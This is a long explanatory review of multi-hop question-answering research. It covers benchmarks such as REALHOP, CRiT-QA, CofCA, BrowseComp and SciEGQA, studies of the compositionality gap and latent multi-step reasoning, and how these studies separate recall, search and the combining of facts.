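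The competing paths are either strict or flexible. A strict path goes wrong at exactly the step it is meant to protect. To protect the authorship step, for instance, the text might say that Evan's son translated another manuscript and name the museum that displays it. A flexible path may go wrong later, such as by saying that a museum stores a manuscript without displaying it. A question is dropped unless every step keeps at least one complete strict path.

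Adding false paths can create a second correct answer. When Bhuiya and colleagues made false paths by changing ordinary words, they discarded 13 of 132 examples because a fake paragraph contradicted a real one. REALHOP uses models to check the planned facts and the finished text for such problems. Two people then checked 100 of the rebuilt MuSiQue questions, with a third settling disagreements, and accepted 98. The other two each had a pronoun that referred to the wrong person.

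### Which changes mattered

Tao and colleagues tested several versions of the same 73 MuSiQue questions to separate the effects. They measured accuracy on three current models and six earlier ones, including GPT-4o, but measured the necessity rate only on the current models. All figures are averages in percent.

| Version | Necessity rate | Accuracy, current models | Accuracy, earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
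| Original MuSiQue | 23.3 | 94.9 | 65.5 |
| Rewritten facts, no competing paths | 57.9 | 93.0 | 58.8 |
| Rewritten facts and flexible paths | 85.2 | 89.8 | 34.2 |
| Rewritten facts and strict paths | 86.8 | 87.9 | 25.3 |
| Rewritten facts and both kinds of path | 91.3 | 82.8 | 19.5 |

Rewriting the facts more than doubled the necessity rate and barely affected the current models' accuracy. Much of the models' success on the original questions when evidence was missing must therefore have come from memory, or from other passages that mentioned the real names. But the experiment combined new names with split facts, so it can't show how much each contributed.

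Even at a rate of 57.9%, many answers survived a deletion. Without a competing path, a model that loses the fact about Evan's son can still answer Harbor Museum if no other museum displays a manuscript. A model that needed only the last passage would have a rate of about 41% on these 73 questions, given their mix of two, three and four steps. The models had higher rates than that, so they needed earlier passages at least some of the time.

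Either kind of competing path alone raised the rate to about 86%, and using both raised it to 91.3%. The competing paths also caused most of the drop in accuracy. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 71.2% on the original questions to 16.4% on the full version, while Gemini 3.6 Flash's fell only from 93.2% to 89.0%.

On all 790 MuSiQue questions, the full construction raised the average necessity rate from 27.4% to 94.4%. The three models still answered between 68.5% and 83.5% of the questions correctly with the whole text. The necessity rate also rose by 67 to 70 points among questions that a model answered correctly in both versions, so the models' new errors don't explain the increase.

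About two-thirds of the wrong answers matched the answer at the end of a competing path. The models had usually found a complete chain but followed the wrong relation somewhere along it. These errors are more informative than a blank or an unrelated name because they point to the detail the model missed.

In the MuSiQue version, the necessity rate also doesn't show that a model needs both halves of a split fact, because each deletion removes a whole paragraph. For example, removing the paragraph with the catalogue entry could remove both statements about *Winter Letters*.

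### Sixteen models on long documents

Tao and colleagues also made 216 questions set in documents from LongBench v2, a multiple-choice test of long reading. The documents range from about 11,000 to 575,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. For these questions, the researchers started from invented chains and used the original questions only as a guide to style.

Sixteen models gave short answers, and the researchers averaged three attempts. Claude Opus 5 came first with 82.6%, GPT-5.6 Sol second with 64.5%, and Kimi K2.6 last with 26.1%. On the original multiple-choice questions, the same models all scored between 58.3% and 72.2%.

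The multiple-choice format wasn't the main reason for the difference, although guessing can narrow the range of scores on such a test. When the researchers turned the new questions into multiple choice, using the ends of competing paths as wrong options, scores still ranged from 35.2% to 94.4%.

The original test has only 216 questions, so each score has a margin of error of about six points either way, and most of the differences between models could be due to chance. The new test separates models far more clearly, but the differences may partly reflect how well models find a few inserted sentences in a very long document, as well as how well they combine facts. Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 83.5% of the rebuilt MuSiQue questions but only 41.2% of the long-document ones. The questions are different, but the much longer text probably accounts for a good part of that gap.

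### CRiT-QA and FalseCoTQA

Unlike REALHOP, CRiT-QA keeps the original MuSiQue question when it invents new facts. Yun and colleagues had a language model turn each MuSiQue question into a series of facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object. The model kept the relations and the subjects named in the question, but invented a new object for each fact. It then rewrote the supporting paragraphs to match. In the question about the county where Mark Dismore was born, Dismore would keep his name but have an invented birthplace in an invented county.

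A model that learned about Dismore in training must therefore ignore that information, whereas it has no earlier information about Evan Hale to ignore. CRiT-QA tests whether a model follows the text as well as whether it can use several facts. Following the text matters in practice when a company's documents differ from what a model learned in training, but testing both abilities together makes a wrong answer harder to interpret.

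The false chains, one per step, each depart from the true chain at a different point. Models did worst on the longest questions:

| Model | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.6 | 55.0 | 46.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.8 | 49.5 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4o | 52.8 | 47.9 | 36.5 |

A four-step question has twice as many false chains as a two-step one, so these F1 scores don't show that longer reasoning alone makes questions harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score barely fell from two steps to three.

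CRiT-QA prevents models from answering from memory. Without any text to read, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, both scored zero on exact match. But Yun and colleagues didn't remove one fact at a time, so their results don't show how often a model needed every step.

That test matters because a dataset can become much harder without each fact becoming much more necessary. FalseCoTQA, from 2025, adds false chains grounded in known facts. In the audit by Tao and colleagues, average accuracy on FalseCoTQA was lower than all three models' scores on REALHOP's rebuilt MuSiQue questions, but its necessity rate of 43.5% was less than half of REALHOP's. Although the samples differ, the false chains evidently caused many errors while leaving other ways to reach the right answer. Models may remember the true facts about real things that appear alongside those chains.

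### Would anyone ask these questions?

Joining questions automatically tends to produce questions that few people would ever ask, such as when the captors of Malakoff reached the region around Philipsburg, and some that make no sense. Tao and colleagues had to drop seven of the 80 MuSiQue questions they first chose for their comparison of versions. One was to name the child of Mahmoud Mirza's father. All nine models answered "Mahmoud Mirza", which is true, but the reference answer was Ahmad Shah Qajar. A four-step question about coins, the Portuguese and the border of Thailand had no clear meaning.

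The researchers looked for faults only among questions that at most two of the nine models had answered correctly, so they may have missed faults in the rest. If about 9% of MuSiQue is faulty, a model with an accuracy in the high eighties may have little room to improve.

Better checking can reduce the number of faulty questions. A more basic objection is that even a perfect set of planned chains is unlike real reading. Tao and colleagues accept that their invented names and chains don't cover the full range of what people want to know. In REALHOP, every needed fact has a planned place and every step has a rival, but in an encyclopedia or a company's files, the same fact often appears in several places, and a reader may already know some of the facts. Being able to answer when one page is missing makes a model more useful, even though it lowers the model's necessity rate.

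Tao and colleagues rebuilt 81 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark whose questions require combining information from linked Wikipedia articles. On the original questions, the three models answered about 98% correctly but had necessity rates of only 7% to 8%, so for nearly all of these questions, removing any one marked piece of evidence made no difference to the answer. After rebuilding, the necessity rates were 89% to 90%.

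The best defence of artificial questions is that they test an ability that ordinary questions leave uncertain. Bhuiya and colleagues argue that a model credited with multi-hop reasoning should also manage in unusual cases where several answers look plausible, such as summarising a debate in which both sides make plausible arguments. A lawyer's question about two companies with similar names, or a doctor's about two patients with similar histories, would also be closer to REALHOP than to trivia. The facts would be new to the model, and the wrong company's or patient's record could supply a complete but wrong answer.

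This defence works only if the model being tested can't recognise the right path by its style. Yun and colleagues warn that text written by a language model may contain stylistic clues. In both CRiT-QA and REALHOP, models wrote the true facts as well as the false ones, so an artificial tone alone wouldn't identify the answer. In REALHOP, a model might still use position to find the true facts, because they go into the passages that held the original evidence, while the false ones go wherever they fit.

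It is also unclear how well a ranking on planned chains predicts performance on other work. Gemini 3.5 Flash ranked first of the 16 models on the original LongBench v2 questions but twelfth on the rebuilt ones. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Grok 4.6 ranked above the versions they replaced only on the rebuilt test, which is a small point in its favor. A stronger check would compare both rankings with how well the models answer new questions that people ask about their own documents.

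## Telling combination apart from recall and search

Suppose a model gives the wrong birth year for the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*. It may not know that John Boyne wrote the book, or it may not know when he was born. If it had to search, it may have found the article on the book but not the one on Boyne. Or it may have had both facts and failed to combine them. A right answer doesn't show that the model combined the facts either, because it may have learned the year 1971 directly from a page about the book.

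Researchers narrow down these possibilities by changing what the model gets:

| What the model gets | What a wrong answer can mean | Could the model have memorised the final answer? |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | It lacked a fact or didn't combine the facts | Yes |
| The question and a search tool | It didn't find a fact or didn't combine the facts | Yes |
| The question and all the needed evidence | It misread the evidence or didn't combine the facts | Yes |
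| The question and evidence about invented things | It misread the evidence or didn't combine the facts | No |

### The compositionality gap

When a model has only the question, researchers can check its recall by also asking for each fact separately. Press and colleagues did this in 2022 with the GPT-3 models, which answered from memory. They took the questions for which a model knew both single facts and measured how often it missed the combined question. They called the result the compositionality gap:

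gap = questions with both facts known but the combined answer wrong ÷ questions with both facts known

If a model knows both facts for 200 questions and misses 80 of the combined questions, its gap is 40%.

Their main dataset, Compositional Celebrities, asks for an attribute of a celebrity's birthplace, such as the capital of the country where a singer was born. Each fact appears on many pages, but few pages combine them, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the final answer. The gap stayed at about 40% as the models grew. Larger models answered more single-fact questions correctly, but when they got both facts right, they still got the combined question wrong about as often as smaller models did.

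The measure doesn't rule out guessing. *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (2024) uses 6,547 of these questions, and the intermediate answer is always one of 117 countries. A model that guesses a common country will sometimes answer the combined question correctly, which makes the gap look smaller than it is.

### Newer models, with and without written reasoning

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) repeated the measurement on more recent models. The table gives the average gap over four tasks with 100 examples each. The number after a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

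| Model | Gap | Compared with | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B | 72% | Llama 3, 405B | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 74% | OLMo 2, 32B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% | DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | o4-mini, which reasons in writing | 18% |

Increasing model size helped here, though the gap didn't shrink between the 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3. In written reasoning, also called chain of thought, a model works through the steps in text before it answers. This turns a two-step question into two single-step ones, because the model can write down "John Boyne" and then recall his birth year. Khandelwal and Pavlick caution that OpenAI doesn't publish enough about o4-mini to show that reasoning caused its whole improvement.

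These gaps aren't directly comparable with the 40% from 2022, because Khandelwal and Pavlick showed a model ten pairs, such as a book title and a year, and then gave it a new title, rather than asking a question in an ordinary sentence. The model therefore had to work out what the pairs had in common before it could answer. Two of the four tasks also involve no facts about the world. In one, the model gives the Spanish for a word's opposite, and in the other, it adds 100 to a number and doubles the result.

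Even the wording of a question can change the result. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests three small models on 20 two-step chains. The models recalled at least 19 of the 20 facts for each step, but correctly answered only 11 or 12 of the combined questions. Rephrasing the questions raised the score of one model, Qwen3-1.7B, from 12 to 14. The models often gave the answer to the first step, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. That error is good evidence of a failure to combine facts, because the model has plainly found the first one.

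A correct answer doesn't prove that the model used the intermediate fact. Khandelwal and Pavlick examined this with the logit lens, a method that translates a model's internal state at each layer into the words it most resembles. When Llama 3 3B gave the Spanish translation of a word's opposite, the English opposite usually appeared partway through. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name usually didn't appear. The model may have linked films directly to years, though the name could also have been present in a form the method can't detect.

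### Facts that a model learned separately

To rule out memorised answers, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught models invented facts. One fact might be that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They made 693 such pairs and trained four models, including GPT-4o, on 30 wordings of each fact. For 450 pairs, the training also included a question combining the two facts, so that the models could learn to answer such questions. The researchers tested the models on the other 243 pairs.

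The models recalled the single facts and usually answered the new combined questions when they could reason in writing. When they had to answer at once, they did no better than chance. In other tests from the same study, however, they combined facts without written reasoning when both invented facts were in the same prompt or the same training document, and often when only one of the facts was invented. For example, a model that had learned that Kevin's favorite programming language is Python could often say who created Kevin's favorite language.

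The failure must therefore have come from how the models had learned the facts. The order in which a model stores them may matter. A language model passes its input through a series of layers, and if it stores Hay's birthplace in an earlier layer than Russ's marriage, the input has already passed the birthplace by the time the model identifies Hay as the spouse. Facts stored at random would be in the right order about half the time, so if order were the only problem, accuracy would be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced a model to store the facts in the right order, and it still failed.

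In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on artificial facts. The training set included every fact on its own, but only some of the facts also appeared in two-step questions. The models could answer a new two-step question if its second fact had been the second step of another question in training. They failed if they had seen that fact only on its own, even though they could recall it.

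When a model answers a single-fact question, its lower layers retrieve the answer and its upper layers only have to output it. The upper layers therefore don't learn to use one fact to look up another, which the second step of a two-step question requires. Zhang and colleagues largely solved the problem by passing the input through the same layers twice, so that the layers that look up facts can use the result of the first pass during the second.

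Larger models trained in the usual way don't necessarily learn to combine facts. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports that three sizes of GPT-2 recalled 93% or 94% of single facts but answered only 1% of two-step questions. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models of up to 8B parameters had to work out one person's birth year from that of another person born in the same year. Only the largest models got about half right, and most of their advantage disappeared when the prompt contained 500 tokens of background text.

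### Two to five steps without written reasoning

The strongest models of 2026 do much better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, chained well-known facts that have little to do with each other. One question asks which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Few pages would state such a combination, and always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. The models had to answer immediately:

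| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

For four steps, every model scored at or near chance. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini come from prompts that ended by counting from 1 to 300. The numbers contain no information about the question, but they give a model more computation before it answers. Without them, Gemini's scores were 46% and 18%. Gemini's figures are also less certain because Google doesn't let users turn its reasoning off. To limit this, Greenblatt started the model's answer for it and marked a response wrong if it showed reasoning.

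These are ordinary accuracy scores, so some of the errors may come from missing facts, though two further experiments suggest that most don't. In one, Greenblatt put the facts into the prompt as tables, such as a list of Nobel Prize winners by year. Claude Opus 4.5 answered two- and three-step questions perfectly if the prompt repeated the problem, and more than 75% of the four-step ones. But looking up an exact match in a table is easier than recalling a fact, so this result shows only that the number of steps wasn't an obstacle in itself.

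The other experiment compares facts that a model can recall independently with facts that it must recall in sequence. Opus 4.5 correctly added two facts, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, 85.7% of the time. When the question asked for the element whose atomic number was the sum, its accuracy fell to 7.3%. Naming an element from its number is easy on its own, so the difficulty came from having to do it with a number the model had just calculated. Comparison questions resemble the addition task because neither fact is needed to find the other, while bridge questions resemble the element task.

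By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could manage longer chains. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 questions, with at least 20 attempts at each. One asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one whose name a capital city's airport bears, and different versions identify the capital more or less directly:

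| How the question identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| The farthest downstream on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |
| The same, but naming the birth city as Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but naming the river as the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |

The first two versions differ only in whether the model has to recall that Einstein was born in Ulm. Astra can almost certainly recall this fact, yet its score was 42 points lower on the version that required it to. Most of that drop must come from the extra step rather than a missing fact.

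Subramani estimates Astra's limit at four or five steps when some of the facts are rare, and Sol's at two or three. The test was informal, and repeated attempts at one question give little evidence about other questions. But Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 questions, and OpenAI's system reported no hidden reasoning on any attempt. Astra may do better because it sends its input through some layers more than once, as the small models of Zhang and colleagues do. OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater general intelligence.

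### CofCA and rewritten evidence

A model that is given the evidence can still answer correctly from memory. REALHOP and CRiT-QA address this by using invented facts. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) did the same in an earlier benchmark, *CofCA*, and also tested each step separately. They had a language model replace the names and key phrases in 300 Wikipedia passages, then translated the text into Chinese and back to change its wording. A language model wrote questions of two, three and four steps about the new text, along with the simple questions that make up each one, and people checked the results.

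GPT-4 had an F1 of 82.3 on a sample of HotpotQA and 62.8 on CofCA's two-step questions. This suggests that memory was worth nearly 20 points, but the questions differ, and the new ones may just be harder. Wu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by rewriting 300 passages from HotpotQA itself. These are the F1 scores:

| Model | Original passages | After replacing names and key phrases | After rewording as well |
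|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 86.9 | 78.4 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4 | 78.6 | 70.5 | 67.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.4 | 66.8 | 60.2 |

GPT-4's score now drops by 11 points, with only eight from changing the facts and the other three from rewording the text. The original wording may have helped the model remember the real passage, or the translation may have made the text less clear. Memory therefore helped GPT-4 on HotpotQA, but probably less than the first comparison suggests.

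The simple questions make it possible to calculate a compositionality gap for text that the models couldn't have memorised. The table groups the results for CofCA's 300 two-step questions:

| Result | o1-preview | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both simple questions right, whole question right | 45.2% | 36.3% | 13.3% |
| Both simple questions right, whole question wrong | 9.8% | 12.3% | 9.3% |
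| A simple question wrong, whole question right | 8.9% | 8.0% | 17.7% |
| A simple question wrong, whole question wrong | 36.1% | 43.3% | 59.7% |

GPT-4 answered both simple questions correctly for 48.6% of the items. For 12.3% of all items, it answered both correctly but missed the whole question, so its gap is 12.3 ÷ 48.6, or 25%. The gap is 18% for o1-preview and 41% for GPT-3.5.

But these failures to combine account for only about a fifth of GPT-4's errors on the two-step questions. In the rest, it also missed at least one of the simple questions, so it may not have understood one of the facts. Exact-match scoring inflates all of these error figures to some degree. It also affects the third row of the table, where Wu and colleagues treat the answers as right for the wrong reasons, because some of the simple answers marked wrong were probably just worded differently.

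CofCA comes close to isolating combination because a model has all the text and can't have memorised it. But the model must still find the relevant sentences, and this is harder for the whole question than for the simple ones, because the whole question only describes the person or thing that the second simple question names.

Training on invented worlds provides separate evidence that combining facts is a distinct skill. Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, trained models on questions such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person who likes birdwatching?" Each prompt contained articles on all 25 people in a fictional world. After training, the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, had F1 scores 56% to 131% higher than before on HotpotQA and four other benchmarks. The training contained no facts about the real world, so the model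 must have become better at using the supplied text rather than learned more answers. Training on real questions of the same kind as the test still worked better.

### Why the second document is hard to find

A bridge question, such as the HotpotQA question about Buddy Hield's team, often doesn't name the subject of its second document, while a comparison question usually names both subjects. Samadi and Rafiei (2023) give an example of each in *Performance Prediction for Multi-hop Questions*. Their bridge question asks for the birth year of the actor who co-starred with Sidney Poitier in *Little Nikita*. The article on the film identifies him as River Phoenix. Their comparison question asks whether Stanley Kubrick and Elio Petri came from different countries.

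Samadi and Rafiei express the difference as probabilities. Let q be the question and d₁ and d₂ the two documents. P(d₂ | q, d₁) is the chance of finding d₂ using both the question and d₁. The chance of finding both documents is then:

Bridge: P(d₁ | q) × P(d₂ | q, d₁)

Comparison: P(d₁ | q) × P(d₂ | q)

Suppose a system has a 50% chance of finding any document whose subject it can name, and a 1% chance of finding one whose subject it can't. For the question about Kubrick and Petri, it finds both documents 25% of the time. For the *Little Nikita* question, it also finds both 25% of the time if it reads the film's article and then searches for Phoenix, but only 0.5% of the time if it searches just once.

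Some questions that HotpotQA labels as bridge questions don't have this problem. For each question in the training set, Samadi and Rafiei checked whether the question shared a rare term with each of its two documents, and whether the documents shared one with each other. Only about 20% of the questions were linked to just one document, which was linked to the other. About 14% were linked to both documents, but the documents weren't linked to each other. In 63%, all three were linked, so a system might find both documents directly from the question. These percentages are rough, because sharing a rare term doesn't guarantee that a search will succeed. But they imply that a system can often find both documents without working out the chain.

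*QueryFlow* (Huang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that updates its query as it gathers evidence. For example, when asked where the writer of *The Hobbit* was born, the system can identify the writer and then favor pages about him over pages about the book.

Huang and colleagues also use two measures of search that are easy to confuse. Recall is the share of the needed documents that a system finds. Full recall is the share of questions for which it finds all of them. A system that always finds only one of two needed documents has a recall of 50% and a full recall of 0%. A system that finds both documents for half the questions and neither for the rest scores 50% on both measures. Only the second system ever gives the model both documents to combine. With ten documents per question, QueryFlow improved recall by 5.0 points over earlier systems but full recall by 8.4, and the share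 of correct answers rose by 8.0.

Full recall is also a stricter check than that of Zarrinkia and colleagues, who checked only whether the answer appeared anywhere in the retrieved text. When it did, Llama-3.3-70B still correctly answered only 40.3% of MuSiQue questions and 54.8% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions, but 81.3% of HotpotQA questions. Part of MuSiQue's lower score may be due to search failures that this check missed, because its questions need up to four passages.

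### Comparing no documents, retrieved documents and supplied evidence

The most direct way to separate the causes is to give one model the same questions under several conditions. *Fact, Fetch, and Reason* (2024) introduced FRAMES, a benchmark for systems that search before they answer. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), FRAMES has 824 questions, each needing two to 15 Wikipedia articles. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a leading model of 2024, answered 40% correctly with no articles, 66% when it could search in several rounds, and about 73% when given all the needed articles.

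Better search could therefore have added only about seven points to the 66%. The model missed the other 27% even when given the articles, so those errors came from reading, combining or calculating, or from faults in the questions. Because the model scored 40% without search, more than half of its correct answers with search may not have needed it. Supplying the articles is now nearly useless for comparing systems, since the three current models that Tao and colleagues tested this way in 2026 answered about 98% of a sample correctly.

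For MultiHop-RAG, Tang and Yang (2024) wrote 2,556 questions about 609 recent news articles and recorded the evidence for each question. Search mattered far more here than on FRAMES. GPT-4 answered 56% of the questions correctly with retrieved text and 89% with the recorded evidence. Their system searched only once per question, while the best result on FRAMES came from several rounds of search, and this probably explains much of the difference between the two benchmarks. The 33-point gap reflects their search method as much as the questions.

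News articles also make memorised answers less likely, at least until models train on them. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) used this idea on a larger scale in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*. They generated over 10,000 multiple-choice questions about events of 2024 and tested three models whose training had ended before then. Each question has four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right.

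| Model | No documents | Retrieved documents | After training on the articles | After training on similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.6% | 65.4% | 32.0% | 81.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.8% | 67.2% | 32.9% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned | 32.6% | 75.3% | 39.2% | 88.4% |

The first column confirms that the models knew little about the events. The rest of the table is weaker evidence about combination than the study's title suggests. A language model wrote each question from a single 200-token piece of text, while the search returned pieces of up to 1,000 tokens. One retrieved piece could therefore contain everything needed to answer a question, and such a question doesn't require several pieces of evidence if evidence is counted in retrieved pieces. The study also didn't test the models with the right text supplied, so we can't tell how many of the errors with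 retrieved documents were failures of search.

The most surprising result is in the last column, where models without documents beat models with them. A model may have learned the answer to a test question from a similar training question, because the training and test questions came from the same event descriptions, and two language models each wrote questions about every piece of text.

### From fixed passages to the open web

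Newer benchmarks require much longer searches. BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 1,266 human-written questions whose answers are short and easy to check but hard to find. The question writers typically started with an obscure answer and described it through several loosely related clues, each of which fits thousands of pages. When the benchmark was released, GPT-4o with a browsing tool answered 1.9% of the questions correctly, and OpenAI's Deep Research agent answered 51.5%. In February 2026, Anthropic reported 84% for Claude Opus 4.6.

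These scores mix combination with search more than those from any of the tests above. An agent has to choose queries, decide which pages to open, keep track of the clues and know when to stop. Combining the facts at the end may be the easiest part, since the writers made sure correct answers are easy to confirm. The web also changes, and different agents use different search engines, so two scores may not be for the same task.

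BrowseComp-Plus (2025) removes some of this variation by giving every agent the same collection of about 100,000 documents, with labels for the ones that support each answer. Researchers can then change the search engine while keeping the same model. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions with a standard keyword search and 70.1% with a stronger search model. Only the search engine changed, so the 14-point gain must come from search. The remaining errors still have mixed causes, but researchers can use the labels to check whether an agent's searches ever returned the evidence it needed.

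MoNaCo (2025) has 1,315 questions that a person might ask but would need hours to answer. Many need dozens of documents because answering them means checking every member of a group, such as every country in a region. The best model at the time had an F1 of 61.2.

With this many facts, small error rates add up. If a model gets each of 40 facts right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all 40 right only 45% of the time (0.98⁴⁰). A low score on MoNaCo may therefore reflect occasional mistakes in recall or search, even if the model never fails to combine the facts correctly. To find out how many of the errors come from combining facts, researchers would have to supply the verified facts and ask only for the final step.

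## Whether these questions form a difficulty class of their own

Benchmarks often report a separate score for questions that need several pieces of evidence, and it is usually lower than for other questions. The reason could be that combining evidence is difficult in itself, or just that these questions happen to involve longer texts, more tables or rarer facts. They form a difficulty class of their own only if needing several pieces of evidence makes them harder than comparable questions that need one.

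### What the labels record

*LongBench* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2023), a test of reading long texts, separates questions about one document from questions about several. The single-document category covers stories, scientific papers and a mixture of reports, legal documents and articles. The multi-document category takes its English questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, and its Chinese questions from DuReader, which draws on a Chinese search engine. The researchers added distractors to the English questions up to a maximum length, and to the Chinese questions up to a total of 20 documents. The categories therefore reflect how many documents a model receives, which may be more than it needs. In HotpotQA's own distractor setting, only about a third of the questions need both supporting paragraphs.

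*LongBench v2* (2024) uses the same two categories, with 175 single-document and 125 multi-document questions. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a new language model, still lists the two categories separately. *XL-DocBench* (2026), a test on very long professional documents, instead records whether the evidence is on one page, on several pages of one file or in several files. Of its 1,519 questions, 72.6% have evidence on more than one page.

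*CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 4,409 questions for systems that consult web pages and a knowledge graph before answering. It sorts questions by what they ask into eight types, one of which, "multi-hop", makes up 9% of the total. Multi-hop questions in CRAG require chaining facts together, as in asking who acted in Ang Lee's latest film. Comparison questions, such as whether Adele or Ed Sheeran started performing earlier, also need two facts, and questions that ask for a count or a list can too.

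CRAG's label therefore leaves out most of the questions that need several facts. *KERAG* (2025), which uses a part of CRAG based on knowledge graphs, reports that 43% of the questions need one hop, 49% need two and 8% need three. More than half need at least two hops, but only 38 of the 1,182 questions (3%) are labelled multi-hop.

Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SciEGQA*, came closer to recording what a question needs. They collected 80 scientific papers as page images, and annotators divided the pages into regions before anyone wrote a question. A region is the smallest area that makes sense alone, such as a paragraph, or a table with its title and notes. Experts then wrote 1,623 questions and marked the regions needed to answer each one. The label follows from those marks:

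- one region (46% of questions);
- several regions on one page (34%);
- several regions on different pages (20%).

The expert had to confirm that every marked region was necessary. A reviewer then checked that the regions together were enough to answer the question, but nobody tested whether a model or a person could answer it with one region missing.

### The argument in four premises

The case for a difficulty class has four premises:

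1. Questions that need several pieces of evidence get lower scores.
2. The gap remains when models receive the evidence and don't have to find it.
3. Length, arithmetic and obscure facts don't explain the gap.
4. The label predicts which questions new models will get wrong.

Questions that need several pieces of evidence form a difficulty class of their own only if models do worse on them than on questions that need one piece. This gap must remain when models are given the evidence, since otherwise the difficulty would lie in searching. It must also appear in new models, or the label would describe only the models of one year.

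### Do these questions score lower?

In the original LongBench results, GPT-3.5 averaged 45.1 on single-document questions and 36.2 on multi-document ones. Most of that gap comes from the Chinese questions. GPT-3.5 scored 61.2 on the Chinese single-document set, its highest score on any of the eight sets, and 28.7 on DuReader, the Chinese multi-document set, which uses a different scoring measure. On the English sets, three in each category and all scored by F1, it averaged 39.7 on single-document questions and 38.7 on multi-document ones. Its score on the multi-document set HotpotQA (51.6) was more than twice its score on NarrativeQA (23.6), a single-document set about long stories. Two of the eight models tested did better on the English multi-document sets than on the English single-document ones.

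*LongBench v2* gives stronger evidence, because people found its multi-document questions harder too. Experts answered 55% of the single-document questions correctly and 36% of the multi-document ones, although the multi-document texts were shorter (a median of 34,000 words against 51,000). With this many questions, a 19-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Difficulty still depended heavily on the subject. The experts scored 61% on the 23 multi-document questions about news, better than their single-document average, and must have scored about 30% on the other 102. The experts' scores also don't directly show how hard the questions are for machines. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026), which presents a way for several copies of a model to work together, reports averages between 59.8% and 67.5% on the same 125 questions with four recent models.

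Lower scores are therefore common but not universal, and an average over a category can hide which questions caused them.

### How much of the gap remains when models have the evidence

SciEGQA is the best test of this, because the same models answered the same questions with three amounts of text. A model counted as right if at least three of five language-model judges accepted its answer. The table gives average accuracy for 11 models, in percent:

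| What the model received | One region | Several regions, one page | Several pages | Gap, one region to several pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole paper | 40.5 | 37.2 | 29.1 | 11.4 |
| Only the pages with evidence | 71.0 | 70.7 | 64.7 | 6.3 |
| Only the regions with evidence | 76.9 | 76.0 | 69.7 | 7.2 |

Finding the evidence was the largest problem for every group. Once the models had the evidence, the gap between one-region and multi-page questions shrank from 11.4 points to 7.2, so 63% of it remained.

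That percentage depends on measuring the gap in percentage points. When the models had the whole paper, their error rate on multi-page questions was 1.19 times their error rate on one-region questions (70.9% against 59.5%). When they had only the evidence, it was 1.31 times as high (30.3% against 23.1%), so the gap grew by this measure. The whole-paper average also includes three models that answered fewer than 17% of all questions correctly in that setting, which is too few to show much of a gap between groups.

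The middle column is harder to reconcile with a difficulty class. If a region counts as a piece of evidence, questions with several regions on one page need several pieces, just as multi-page questions do. Yet when the models had only the evidence, they scored 0.9 points lower on these same-page questions than on one-region questions, a difference that could easily be chance. With the two multi-region groups combined, the gap to one-region questions is about six points when the models have the whole paper and about three when they have only the evidence. Most of the remaining gap comes from questions whose evidence is on different pages.

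The three groups also contain different questions, and nobody matched them for subject or for the kind of reasoning they require. An expert given two pages may ask for a comparison between experiments, while an expert given one paragraph may ask what it states. The multi-page group has only 318 questions, so the 7.2-point gap has a margin of error of up to about six points. The gap is probably real, but these results can't show that having several pages caused it.

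### The same evidence as pictures and as text

In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues changed the form of the evidence. They gave one model, Qwen3.5-27B, 100 questions from each group, either with images of the evidence or with text that a program had extracted from those images. These are the percentages it got right:

| Form of the evidence | One region | Several regions, one page | Several pages |
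|---|---|---|---|
| Images of the regions | 92 | 89 | 90 |
| Images of whole pages | 86 | 83 | 85 |
| Text extracted from the regions | 71 | 60 | 44 |
| Images of every block that a layout program found on the pages | 79 | 78 | 57 |

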